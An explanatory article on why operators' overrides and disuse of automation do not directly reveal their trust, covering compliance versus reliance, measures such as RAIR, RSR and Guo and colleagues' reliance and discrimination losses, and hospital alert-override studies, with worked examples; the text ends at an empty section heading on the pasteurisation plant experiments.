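# Overrides and disuse as indicators of operator trust in automation, and why reliance does not reveal trust

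## What trust, reliance, override and disuse mean

Trust in automation is a person's attitude towards a machine or program that does part of their work, such as an autopilot, an alarm, a factory controller or software that recommends a decision. Psychologists and engineers have studied it since the 1980s, because people who trust a system too much miss its failures and people who trust it too little lose its benefits. Researchers can't observe an attitude directly, so they often look at how frequently people reject the system's output, follow its alarms, leave it running or switch it off.

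Suppose a company runs a program that recommends settings for a production line. In one month the program makes 1,000 recommendations, and the operators override 120 of them. A manager sees the 12% override rate in the log and concludes that the operators distrust the program.

The manager is right that people tend to go along with systems they trust and override systems they don't, and *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), an influential review of the field, affirms this. But the manager has to infer trust from behaviour, and that inference can fail in two ways. Operators may override or ignore a program they trust, perhaps because they know about a worn part that the program has no data on, or because using it is optional and takes more effort than it saves. They may also accept the output of a program they distrust, because a supervisor requires it or because they have no time to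 check. Cases of the second kind would be among the 880 accepted recommendations, which the manager probably sees as good news. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn et al., 2021) calls this kind of inference a prime example of psychology's "inverse problem", the attempt to work back from behaviour to its cause.

### Trust as an attitude

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, meaning they have something to lose. The agent can be another person or automation.

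Earlier writers had used the word "trust" for an expectation, for a willingness to act, and sometimes for the risky act itself. Lee and See separated these uses with a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. For example, an operator who has watched an automatic pump controller hold its target for a month believes it is reliable (belief), comes to feel that it will get them through the night shift (trust), means to leave it on (intention), and leaves it on (reliance). Intention does not always lead to reliance. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but run out of time to engage it, and cases where the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit.

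Their objection to calling the behaviour itself "trust" is practical. Workload, awareness of the situation and self-confidence (the operator's belief that they can do the task unaided) also influence the behaviour. A researcher who uses the same name for the behaviour and the attitude can't tell whether the behaviour changed because of trust or because of one of these other factors.

Uncertainty and vulnerability belong in the definition because operators need trust only when both are present. An operator who can verify every output in a second, without effort, has certainty and doesn't need trust, nor does an operator who loses nothing if the output is wrong.

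Trust also concerns a particular person or machine doing a particular task. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, point out that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete unless it specifies what they are trusted to do. The same applies to machines. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller lowered operators' trust in that controller but not in similar, independent controllers. If the manager's program recommends both temperatures and pump speeds, a 12% override rate could be an average across one function that operators distrust and another that they trust completely.

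### Reliance, compliance and override

Reliance is acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it, whatever the reason. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) uses the word in roughly this broad sense, for behaviour that follows from the system's advice. The paper is about explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable.

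A second, narrower sense of reliance comes from research on alarms. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer (2004) distinguished two responses to a warning system, compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting as the system directs when it issues a warning. Reliance means not intervening while the system signals no problem. Meyer's example is a simplified cockpit warning for ice in the carburettor, which can make an engine fail. The pilot's possible responses are as follows.

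| | Pilot acts against ice | Pilot flies on as before |
|---|---|---|
| Warning lit | Compliance | Override |
| Warning dark | Override | Reliance in the narrow sense |

A pilot's behaviour can differ between the two rows. A warning that often lights when there is no ice gives the pilot a reason to disregard it when it is lit, but not to doubt it when it is dark. A warning that misses real ice gives the pilot a reason to doubt it when it is dark, but not to disregard it when it is lit. If an analyst pools the rows into one score, a pilot who has correctly learned to believe only one of the two signals may appear to have moderate "trust". The habit of calling these behaviours "trust" goes back to the paper that first separated them, Meyer's earlier *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), which proposed them as two possible dimensions of users' trust.

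In what follows, "reliance" on its own has the broad sense, and the narrow sense always carries its label.

An operator overrides a system by rejecting or reversing its output, or by taking over from it, on a given occasion. Kohn and colleagues call the takeover an "intervention" and doubt that taking over from an autonomous system is comparable to refusing a decision aid's advice. Rejecting a recommendation changes one decision, whereas an operator considering a takeover must decide whether to assume control of the whole system. The same override rate could therefore mean quite different things in the two settings.

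### Use, misuse and disuse

The standard terms for problems in how people use automation come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). They defined use as the voluntary activation or disengagement of automation by its operators, misuse as overreliance on it, and disuse as neglect or underutilisation of it. A fourth term, abuse, covers designers and managers who automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with the result. Use in this sense is voluntary, but a log that shows a system was switched on doesn't show whether the operator had any choice.

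Lee and See give examples of both errors. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) began their report for the US Army Research Laboratory, *A Framework of Automation Use*, from research findings that operators often make both errors.

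A log can record an override, but identifying disuse also requires establishing that the automation would have helped. The manager's 12% figure, which represents 120 overrides in 1,000 cases, therefore does not yet show any disuse. Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. If the program was wrong in all 120 cases and right in the other 880, the operators relied on it appropriately every time.

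Parasuraman and Riley's main example of a cause of disuse is the false alarm. They trace many false alarms to designers who ignored the base rate, which is how often the hazard occurs. Suppose that ice forms on 1 flight in 1,000, and that a detector catches 99% of real ice and gives a false alarm on 1% of flights without it. Over 100,000 flights, it gives 99 true alarms on the 100 flights with ice and 999 false alarms on the 99,900 without it. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9%, are real. A pilot who no longer responds immediately to every alarm has learned that most of them are false, though a designer who looks at the 99% detection rate may call the pilot's behaviour irrational.

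### Trust and trustworthiness

The icing detector also shows why trust has to be kept separate from trustworthiness. Trustworthiness is how capable the system is at the task, whereas trust is something the person has in the system. Lee and See plot trust against trustworthiness and call the match between them calibration. Trust equals capability on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and points below it represent distrust, which may lead to disuse.

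Lee and See define "distrust" relative to how good the system is, so a person with little trust in a poor system is well calibrated and doesn't distrust it. Most managers who say that operators distrust a program mean only that trust is low. Some researchers treat distrust as a separate attitude that can exist alongside trust, a dispute that Kohn and colleagues leave open. Whichever meaning the manager intends, no one can infer miscalibration from the 12% figure without measuring how good the program is.

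Lee and See add a second property, resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose operators rate their trust at 60 out of 100 for a version of the program that is right 70% of the time, and at 63 for a version that is right 95% of the time. Their trust has poor resolution, because a large improvement in the program barely changed it. An investigator who looked only for changes in trust might conclude that the program had not improved.

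### From trust to behaviour

Mayer and colleagues developed their model to describe trust between people in organisations, but automation researchers have widely adopted it because it sets out the steps between judging someone trustworthy and acting on that judgement.

In Mayer and colleagues' model, trust depends partly on perceived trustworthiness, the trustor's view of the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Benevolence and integrity fit machines awkwardly, and Lee and See substitute performance (how well the automation is doing), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it) for the three factors. Trust also depends on the trustor's general propensity to trust, especially before the trustor has any experience with the other party. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to the other party. Their definition is closer to intention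 than Lee and See's, but in both accounts trust precedes the act of relying and is distinct from it.

The next factor is perceived risk, meaning the gains and losses that the trustor sees in the situation, apart from their view of the other party. Mayer and colleagues propose that people compare their trust with this perceived risk. If trust is greater, the person makes themselves vulnerable to the other party, a step called "risk taking in relationship". If perceived risk is greater, they hold back. The outcome then affects how trustworthy they think the other party is, and the cycle repeats.

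A person relies on the other party when trust (T) is greater than perceived risk (R). For illustration, both can be put on a scale from 0 to 100, though the model doesn't supply one. An operator whose trust in the program is 60 accepts its settings for a cheap batch, where R is 40, and overrides them for an expensive batch, where R is 75. The override rate therefore changes with the mix of batches even though trust stays at 60. The manager can infer from one accepted recommendation only that T was above R on that occasion, and from one override only that it was below. Without some knowledge of R, the manager can't tell from either observation how high T is.

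Even this gives the manager too much credit, because the rule assumes that trust and risk alone determine whether one person relies on another. Mayer and colleagues stress that people also cooperate without trust when control mechanisms or a lack of alternatives leave them little choice. In their example, an employee appears to trust a colleague but is counting on a powerful manager to punish that colleague for any harm.

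Kohn and colleagues assigned the measures that researchers use for trust in automation to steps of this model. They placed all nine types of behavioural measure they found, including compliance, reliance in the narrow sense and intervention, at the step called "risk taking in relationship". They write that these are not, strictly speaking, measures of trust, although they are commonly called that. Mayer and colleagues had already taken much the same position, saying that risk taking has to be measured as actual behaviour, while trust itself needs a survey or something like it.

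Using "trust" to mean reliance can make findings seem to conflict when they don't. Scharowski and colleagues compare two experiments on whether explanations affect trust in AI. In the first, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, and "trust" was the percentage of cases in which they relied on the machine's prediction. Explanations raised that percentage. In the second, by Cheng and colleagues, people tried to understand an algorithm for university admissions and reported their trust on a survey scale. Explanations made no difference to the trust they reported. The tasks also differed, so the contrast proves little by itself, but the results don't have to conflict, because the first experiment measured reliance and the second measured trust.

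### Why investigators want behavioural indicators

Questionnaires may come closer to measuring trust than reliance does, but they have faults of their own. Kohn and colleagues note that filling one in usually interrupts the task, which can change the task and make people worse at it. Researchers therefore ask rarely, or wait until the end and depend on participants' memory. Many write their own scale, often a single question, without validating it. Even the most popular published scale, the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, has drawn criticism for a bias towards positive answers and for being less sensitive than other scales.

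Behavioural records avoid most of these problems. Operators accept or override the automation in the course of their work, so the investigator only has to record what they do, and operators don't have to stop, remember or introspect. For a system already in service, the log may also be the only remaining evidence about past months.

Logs also have an advantage in timing. Lee and See describe analyses in which a fault affects trust most strongly at once, with a residual effect that fades over time. A questionnaire at the end of a shift measures trust at only one point in that process, while a log records every decision. Many analysts, however, average the entries. Kohn and colleagues give the example of a block of five decisions, four accepted and one refused, which becomes a "trust rate" of 0.8. The rate is the same whether the refusal came first, before the operator had seen the system work,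 or last, just after it had failed.

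## Counting overrides and correcting for the system's errors

To calculate a "trust rate" such as 0.8, an analyst first has to decide what counts as an override, what counts as a chance to override, and over what period to add them up. The analyst also has to establish whether the operator had already formed a judgement before seeing the output. Different answers to these questions can give very different rates for the same operator.

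### Events, opportunities and periods

The override rate depends on what counts as an override, as research on hospital prescribing software shows. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order and displays an alert if, for example, the dose looks too high for the patient's kidneys. The study *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* counts an override when the physician leaves the order unchanged after an alert, as the same group's earlier study did. It also counts one when the physician orders the identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours. The group added the 48-hour rule because many physicians who appeared to have accepted an alert prescribed the same thing again later. If physicians leave 60 of 100 orders unchanged after an alert, change the other 40, and re-enter the original order in 10 of those 40 cases the next morning, the override rate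 is 60% without the rule and 70% with it.

Takeovers raise a different problem because they last. If an operator switches off a controller at 2 a.m. and leaves it off until 6, this can be recorded as one override or as four hours of manual control. Both are correct, but the duration may overstate the operator's doubts. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* cites a proposal by Lee and Moray that operators lean towards manual control but are reluctant to switch between manual and automatic. By 4 a.m., the operator may be staying in manual only to avoid another switch.

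If the program recommends 180 degrees and the operator enters 178, the analyst also needs a tolerance, fixed in advance, to decide whether that is an override. Researchers who study advice often avoid this yes-or-no question by using the weight of advice, which is how far the person moved from their initial estimate as a fraction of the distance between that estimate and the advice. An operator who first wrote down 170 and then entered 178 moved 8 of the 10 degrees, a weight of 0.8.

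An override rate also needs a denominator, the number of opportunities to override, which excludes outputs that the operator never saw or couldn't refuse. For compliance the denominator is the number of alarms. For reliance in the narrow sense it is the number of silences, but silence has no natural unit. Suppose an ice detector stays silent for ten hours and the pilot acts against ice twice, in different hours. If the analyst divides the time into hours, the pilot left the system alone in 8 of 10 periods, or 80%. With minutes, the figure is 598 of 600, or 99.7%. The problem is hidden in laboratory experiments because they consist of separate trials, each with one silence or one alarm. In the field, actions per hour of silence are easier to compare than these percentages.

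The period over which overrides are counted matters because operators' behaviour changes as they get to know a system. An operator who overrides 20 of the first 50 outputs and 3 of the next 150 has an overall rate of 11.5%, although the rate was 40% at first and 2% afterwards. Kohn and colleagues mention a proposal by Yang and colleagues to measure the "area under the trust curve", which follows trust over time and compares it with the automation's reliability. This requires frequent sampling, which a log already provides. A longer period gives larger counts, but also more time for the software and the staff to change. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, reviewed alert reports from June 2015 to December 2017, and a single average over that period could hide large changes in the override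 rate.

Procedures differ in whether people judge the case before seeing the system's output. In a sequential procedure, they record a decision, see the system's advice, and then decide again. In a concurrent procedure, they see the case and the advice together. Only the sequential procedure shows whether the advice changed anyone's mind. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, nevertheless studied the concurrent one, because many workplaces never ask for an unaided decision and because people may cling to an answer they have already given. A sequential experiment may therefore cause some of the overrides it records.

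*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses two measures with different denominators. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the system's output. The switch fraction, which requires a record of the person's initial judgement, is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed their decision to match. A person who agrees with the system 90% of the time may never have followed it. If their initial judgement already matched the system's output in those cases and they kept it in the rest, their switch fraction would be zero.

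### The behaviours that researchers count

Researchers have also inferred trust from behaviours other than accepting and rejecting. The table below describes eight of the nine behaviours in Kohn and colleagues' inventory.

| Behaviour | What researchers record | What they take it to show |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Share of alarms or recommendations that the person follows | Trust |
| Reliance in the narrow sense | Share of silences in which the person leaves the system alone | Trust greater than self-confidence |
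| Intervention | Takeovers from the system | Distrust strong enough to overcome the reluctance to switch |
| Delegation | Tasks that the person hands over but could have done | Strong trust |
| Verification | Checks on the system's work | Distrust, or a lack of trust |
| Decision time | Time taken to decide about the system's advice | Trust if short |
| Response time | Time taken to react to an event in a task that the system handles | Trust if long |
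| Team performance | Correct decisions by person and system together | Trust, if the system is always right |

The remaining measure is the amount of money a person stakes on the machine in an economic game. Researchers usually run the game after the work, so operating logs don't record it.

Delegation is the strongest positive sign in the table because it requires a deliberate act. Narrow reliance requires no action, so an operator who has fallen asleep scores 100%. Some researchers therefore record how many of the automation's failures the operator detects, to tell trust from inattention. Verification reveals doubts even when the operator goes on to accept the recommendation. An operator who checks every recommendation and then accepts it has perfect compliance but, on the usual reading, little trust. But people also verify less when checking takes more time or effort. In an experiment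 that Kohn and colleagues cite, Pak and colleagues imposed a 30-second penalty for each check. When checking takes little time or effort and there is little else to do, verification may become routine.

Both a quick decision to follow advice and a slow reaction to an emergency can indicate trust. The first suggests that the person saw no need to think the advice over, and the second that the person had left the task to the automation and wasn't ready to take it back. An analyst who confuses the two measures will reverse the conclusion. The evidence on response time is mixed, and Kohn and colleagues note that some researchers advise caution in using it.

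Team performance is the least direct of the eight measures. If the system never errs, the team is wrong only when the person departs from the system's output, so the team's score reflects how often the person accepts that output. If the system makes errors, the score depends on both how many outputs the person rejects and which ones. A competent person can also reach the right answer without consulting the system.

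### False alarms and misses

Meyer's distinction between compliance and narrow reliance implies that frequent false alarms should lower only compliance, and frequent misses should lower only narrow reliance. If experiments confirm this, an analyst can infer from an operator's behaviour which kind of error caused it.

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control*, found support for the prediction in two experiments with 32 and 24 participants. They had participants navigate a simulated unmanned aircraft, search for targets and monitor the aircraft's systems for failures, sometimes with help from an imperfect aid. With unreliable aids, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of the system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. People who can't rely on an aid to report every failure may keep checking the gauges themselves,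 which would take their attention from the search. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and narrow reliance were relatively independent.

A later experiment weakened that conclusion. In *On the independence of compliance and reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students carry out a tracking task while monitoring a system with a diagnostic aid. An aid that tended to miss failures appeared to lower only narrow reliance, as predicted. An aid that tended to give false alarms lowered both compliance and narrow reliance, and it hurt overall performance more. A plausible reason is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, and may conclude from them that the whole device is poor.

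Rice (2009), in *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation*, tested whether the two behaviours could express a single attitude that false alarms damage more. Participants searched aerial photographs for enemy targets while an aid advised them. Rice varied how reliable the aid was and which way it tended to err, then used state-trace analysis, which plots one behaviour against the other across all the conditions. If one variable drove both behaviours, they would rise and fall together and the points would lie along a single curve. Rice concluded that one process could not explain the data.

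Compliance and narrow reliance are therefore separable but not independent. A fall in compliance points fairly clearly to false alarms, but a fall in narrow reliance could come from either misses or false alarms, so the analyst has to check the aid's record to find out which.

### One operator and two aids

Suppose an aid monitors a machine over 200 trials, 40 of which contain a fault. It gives an alarm on 36 of the faults and misses 4. On the 160 trials without a fault, it gives 32 false alarms and stays silent on the other 128. In total, it gives 68 alarms and stays silent 132 times. The operator's overrides are as follows.

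| The aid's output | Number | Overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarm | 36 | 3 |
| False alarm | 32 | 14 |
| Missed fault | 4 | 2 |
| Correct silence | 128 | 4 |
| Total | 200 | 23 |

The operator followed 51 of the 68 alarms, so compliance is 75%. They left the system alone in 126 of the 132 silences, so narrow reliance is 95.5%. The override rate is 23 in 200, or 11.5%. Only 36 of the 68 alarms, or 53%, were real, so the operator followed a larger share of alarms than were real. A manager who wants more trust might still see the 25% of alarms that the operator rejected as the problem. Of the 23 overrides, 16 were right.

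Regrouping the same trials by whether the aid was right is more informative. The aid gave 36 wrong outputs (32 false alarms and 4 misses), and the operator rejected 16 of them, or 44%. It gave 164 right outputs, and the operator rejected 7, or 4.3%. The override rate is an average of these two rates, weighted by how often the aid is wrong:

override rate = (error rate × share of wrong outputs rejected) + (share of right outputs × share of them rejected)

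With these numbers it is 0.18 × 0.444 + 0.82 × 0.043, which is 0.115.

Suppose an engineer then improves the aid so that it errs on only 10 of 200 trials, and the operator still rejects 44% of wrong outputs and 4.3% of right ones. We would expect about 4.4 overrides on wrong outputs and 8.1 on right ones, a rate of about 6.3%. The override rate has nearly halved, and a manager could easily report that trust has grown, even though the operator is as likely as before to reject a wrong output or a right one.

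The operator's usefulness has changed, though. Schoeffer and colleagues write the accuracy of the system as the share of outputs correctly accepted plus the share wrongly overridden, and final accuracy as the share correctly accepted plus the share correctly overridden. Subtracting one from the other gives a simple rule:

final accuracy = the system's accuracy + correct overrides − wrong overrides

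All terms are shares of all trials. The old aid was right 82% of the time, and the operator's overrides raised the result to 86.5% (82 + 8 − 3.5). The new aid is right 95% of the time, but the same operator lowers the result to about 93.2%, because only about 35% of the overrides are now right. The override rate has fallen, which managers like, even though the operator now makes the result worse. The rule also shows why accuracy can't replace a count of overrides. With the old aid, an operator who made 9 overrides, all of them right, would reach the same 86.5% as the one who made 23.

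Real operators would probably adjust to the better aid, so the example shows only the arithmetic and doesn't predict what they would do. Schoeffer and colleagues cite findings by Dunning and colleagues that people over-rely on highly skilled AI and under-rely on less skilled AI. The 44% combines 14 of 32 false alarms with 2 of 4 misses. With so few misses, the operator's true rate of catching them could be anywhere from about 7% to 93% (a 95% confidence interval). Even 200 trials can provide little evidence about how an operator handles a rare kind of error.

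Researchers have applied signal detection theory to people's ability to notice an AI's errors. The theory can also separate the two rejection rates into skill and willingness to reject. It assumes that each output looks more or less suspicious to the operator, who rejects any output beyond some threshold. Skill is how far apart right and wrong outputs lie on that scale, and willingness is where the operator sets the threshold. Converting the rates to z-scores gives −0.14 for 44.4% and −1.72 for 4.3%. The difference between them, 1.58, measures skill, and the midpoint with its sign reversed, 0.93, measures the threshold. A threshold of zero would be neutral, so this operator leans towards acceptance. The threshold is the better candidate for an indicator of trust, because a more skilled operator with the same trust would reject more of the wrong outputs. However, workload and the consequences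 of each kind of mistake also affect the threshold.

### When reviewers judge the overrides

An experimenter knows which outputs were wrong, usually because they arranged the errors, but someone reviewing a workplace log has to find out. Hospitals have done this more than most workplaces because drug alerts are numerous and prescribers reject so many of them. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards of an English hospital and saw them override 69% of 199 alerts. That figure alone does not show that the prescribers distrusted the software or were careless, because someone must first judge which alerts were wrong.

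Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied 157,483 alerts in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*. Prescribers had overridden 82,889 of them, or 52.6%. Reviewers judged an average of 53% of the overrides appropriate, but this figure varied widely by type of alert. Prescribers overrode alerts about a patient's allergies and alerts about kidney function at almost the same rate (77.4% and 78.0%), yet the reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides. Prescribers were mostly correcting poor allergy alerts and mostly ignoring good kidney alerts, a difference that the override rates alone do not show.

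A later study by Nanji and colleagues (2018), *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, found much the same contrast among hospital patients. Prescribers overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers considered about 60% of all the overrides they examined appropriate, but only 2.2% of those for kidney-related alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) systematically reviewed this literature in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* because high override rates had raised doubts about both the alerts and patient safety, and an override rate alone supports either doubt equally.

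The share of overrides that reviewers find appropriate does not measure how many of the system's errors the operator caught. In the worked example, 16 of the 23 overrides were right, but the operator rejected only 16 of the 36 wrong outputs. A reviewer who examines only overrides never sees the 20 wrong outputs that the operator accepted. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* describes a better sample, drawn at random from both overridden and accepted alerts. But the sample covered only 20 kinds of alert that physicians overrode frequently, on the assumption that such alerts were less clinically relevant, and left out kinds that were difficult to judge. That choice suits a hospital looking for alerts to remove, but it probably makes physicians' overrides look more justified than they would across all alerts.

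### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Even when we know whether an output was right, we also need to know the person's initial judgement to interpret their acceptance of it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that a person may accept correct advice because they recognised it as correct, or merely because they had already reached the same answer. Similarly, a physician who accepts wrong advice that a patient has no cancer may have abandoned a correct diagnosis, or may have been going to miss the cancer anyway.

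Schemmer and colleagues therefore use the sequential procedure and discard every case in which the initial judgement and the advice agree. If the person then sticks with the shared answer, no one can tell whose judgement they relied on. If they abandon it for a third answer, they haven't relied on either. Two measures cover the disagreements that remain, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates them as ratios of counts:

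relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the person switched from a wrong judgement to right advice ÷ all cases in which the person was initially wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the person kept a right judgement against wrong advice ÷ all cases in which the person was initially right and the advice was wrong

Both run from 0 to 1, and a person who always told good advice from bad would score 1 on each.

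Suppose the operator in the 200-trial example had recorded a judgement (fault or no fault) before seeing each output of the original aid. On the 164 trials where the aid was right, the operator's own judgement was right 130 times and wrong 34 times. They switched to the aid's answer in 27 of those 34, so RAIR is 79%. On the 36 trials where the aid was wrong, the operator's judgement was right 20 times and wrong 16 times. They kept their own answer in 16 of those 20, so RSR is 80%.

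In 16 (80%) of the 20 wrong outputs that the operator accepted, they had made the same mistake themselves before the aid gave any signal. Those acceptances reflect the difficulty of the trials more than trust in the aid. Excessive trust could explain the other 4, where the operator gave up a correct judgement. The operator's low rejection rate, 44% of wrong outputs, is therefore weak evidence that they believe whatever the aid indicates.

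Using both measures matters because an intervention can raise one and lower the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared ways of explaining an AI's advice. RAIR was 0.3% to 32.9% higher (99% confidence interval) when the explanations included examples than when they only pointed to features of the case. RSR was 1.0% to 24.6% lower (95% confidence interval) with examples than with no explanation. People shown examples were therefore more likely to adopt the AI's answer whether or not it was right. An investigator who measured only the switch fraction would have seen more acceptance and might have interpreted it as trust or an improvement.

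A combined score can mislead in the same way. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. If the advice is right more often than wrong, a general rise in acceptance increases the combined score even if no one gets better at spotting errors.

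*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) adapts these measures to advice from large language models and adds an appropriate reliance ratio, which divides the rate of relying on right advice by the rate of relying on wrong advice. For the operator above, it is 79% divided by 20%, or about 4. The ratio is convenient for ranking interventions, but it does not show how readily people accept advice, which an investigator of trust would want to know. A person who follows 40% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice has a ratio of 4, and so does one who follows 80% and 20%, although the second accepts advice twice as readily.

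### Guo and colleagues' decision-theoretic measure

RAIR and RSR count an acceptance as inappropriate whenever the output turns out to be wrong, even if the aid has a 99% record and nothing in the case indicated the error. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that if an AI's errors are random and undetectable, the best policy is always to follow whichever of the person and the AI performs better on average. They restrict their measures to settings where a substantial share of cases involve errors with a pattern that people could learn.

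*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares the person with a rational decision-maker who has the same information, rather than with hindsight. It defines the reliance level as the probability that the person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own, which is close to the switch fraction. Over-reliance is a reliance level above that of the rational decision-maker and under-reliance is one below it, so neither term applies to a single decision.

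The measure then asks what the departures from rationality cost, using four quantities, each an average payoff per decision:

- The baseline is the payoff from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.
- The benchmark, R, is the payoff of the rational decision-maker, who picks the better option in each case as far as the available information allows.
- The behavioural payoff, B, is what the person actually achieved.
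- The mis-reliant benchmark, Rm, is the best payoff possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the person did but chooses the occasions rationally.

The gap between the benchmark and the baseline, Δ, is the most that combining the person and the AI could add. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two losses:

reliance loss = (R − Rm) ÷ Δ

discrimination loss = (Rm − B) ÷ Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions.

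In the operator example, each correct trial scores one point. The operator and the aid disagreed on 54 trials. Suppose 24 involved an old machine that the operator knows well, where the operator was right 18 times and the aid 6 times. The other 30 involved a new machine, where the aid was right 28 times and the operator twice. A rational decision-maker would follow the operator on the old machine and the aid on the new one, and be right on 46 of the 54. Adding the 130 trials on which both were right gives a benchmark of 176 correct trials. The aid alone would be right on 164, so Δ is 12 trials.

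The rational decision-maker follows the aid in 30 of the 54 disagreements. The operator followed it in 31, and so over-relied by one trial. The best way to follow the aid 31 times is to include one trial on the old machine, which lowers the expected number of correct trials by half a trial, so Rm is 175.5. The operator got 173 right. Reliance loss is 0.5/12, or about 4%, and discrimination loss is 2.5/12, or about 21%. Most of the loss came from choosing the wrong occasions to follow the aid, so a campaign to raise or lower trust in it would do little to reduce the loss.

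Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalyzed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely too much on the AI. Participants did follow the AI more often than was rational, but the reliance loss was very small, and discrimination loss accounted for most of the shortfall.

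Guo and colleagues applied the same analysis to Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, which used the acceptance rate as its measure of trust. The AI was so much better than the participants that always following it beat almost every result they achieved, and even a rational decision-maker gained little from the participants' own judgements. Telling participants how accurate the AI was produced about the same reliance loss as showing them a heatmap of important words, but a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together. In such a setting, a high acceptance rate may simply be a sensible response to a better system.

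The framework requires the person's own judgement on every case, which most working logs don't contain, and an estimate of what a rational decision-maker could have inferred. When every case is unique, as with written reviews, Guo and colleagues can only set upper and lower bounds on this benchmark. Treating the observed cases as the only possible ones makes the estimate too high, because the rational decision-maker then knows every answer. Grouping similar cases makes it too low, because grouping discards information. They used the higher estimate for their main results and checked that the conclusions held with the lower one.

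### The present state of the metrics

Researchers have not settled on any of these measures. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) searched for experiments on AI-assisted decisions that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and kept 22 from 729 search results. Ten used what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which considers only the advice and the final decision. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The other two followed Cabitza and colleagues, who study how far technology dominates its users by classifying all eight combinations of right and wrong initial judgement, advice and final decision, including the four that Schemmer and colleagues discard.

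The most common measure was accuracy, used in 16 of the 22 studies, although accuracy alone doesn't show how people relied on the advice. Thirteen studies reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance, so disuse gets less attention than misuse. RAIR appeared in 10 studies, RSR in 9, and the agreement and switch fractions in 8 each. Twenty studies asked for an initial judgement, which is now standard in this research but still rare in workplaces. Twenty used lay participants or crowd workers, and 7 simulated the AI. Raees and Papangelis also found little work on how reliance develops over repeated use. They warn that measures based on right and wrong answers may not suit generative AI, whose outputs often have no fixed correct version.

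Measures with the same name can also differ. Raees and Papangelis describe over-reliance in their text as agreeing with incorrect advice. The formula in their appendix counts only right initial judgements that the person changed to wrong ones because of the advice, and divides them by all initial disagreements. The operator in the worked example accepted 20 of 36 wrong outputs, so over-reliance is 56% by the description but 7% (4 of 54) by the formula.

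| Measure | Calculation for the same 200 trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 23 of 200 | 11.5% |
| Agreement fraction | 177 of 200 | 88.5% |
| Switch fraction, or Guo and colleagues' reliance level | 31 of 54 | 57% |
| RAIR | 27 of 34 | 79% |
| RSR | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| Over-reliance as acceptance of wrong outputs | 20 of 36 | 56% |
| Over-reliance by the appendix formula | 4 of 54 | 7% |

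A percentage without its denominator is therefore nearly useless for comparing studies or workplaces. Investigators can solve much of the problem by publishing the count for each of the eight combinations of judgement, output and decision that Cabitza and colleagues classify. For this operator, for example, all three were right in 130 trials, and in 27 the operator corrected a wrong judgement by following the aid. Readers can calculate every figure in the table from the eight counts.

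## How trust enters the decision to use automation

Counts of judgements, outputs and decisions record what an operator did. To infer trust from these counts, an investigator also needs to know how operators decide whether to use automation. The classic experiments on that decision date from the early 1990s. John Lee, who later co-wrote Lee and See's review, and his doctoral supervisor, Neville Moray, asked people to run a simulated pasteurisation plant and rate their trust in its automatic controllers as they worked.

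### The pasteurisation plant

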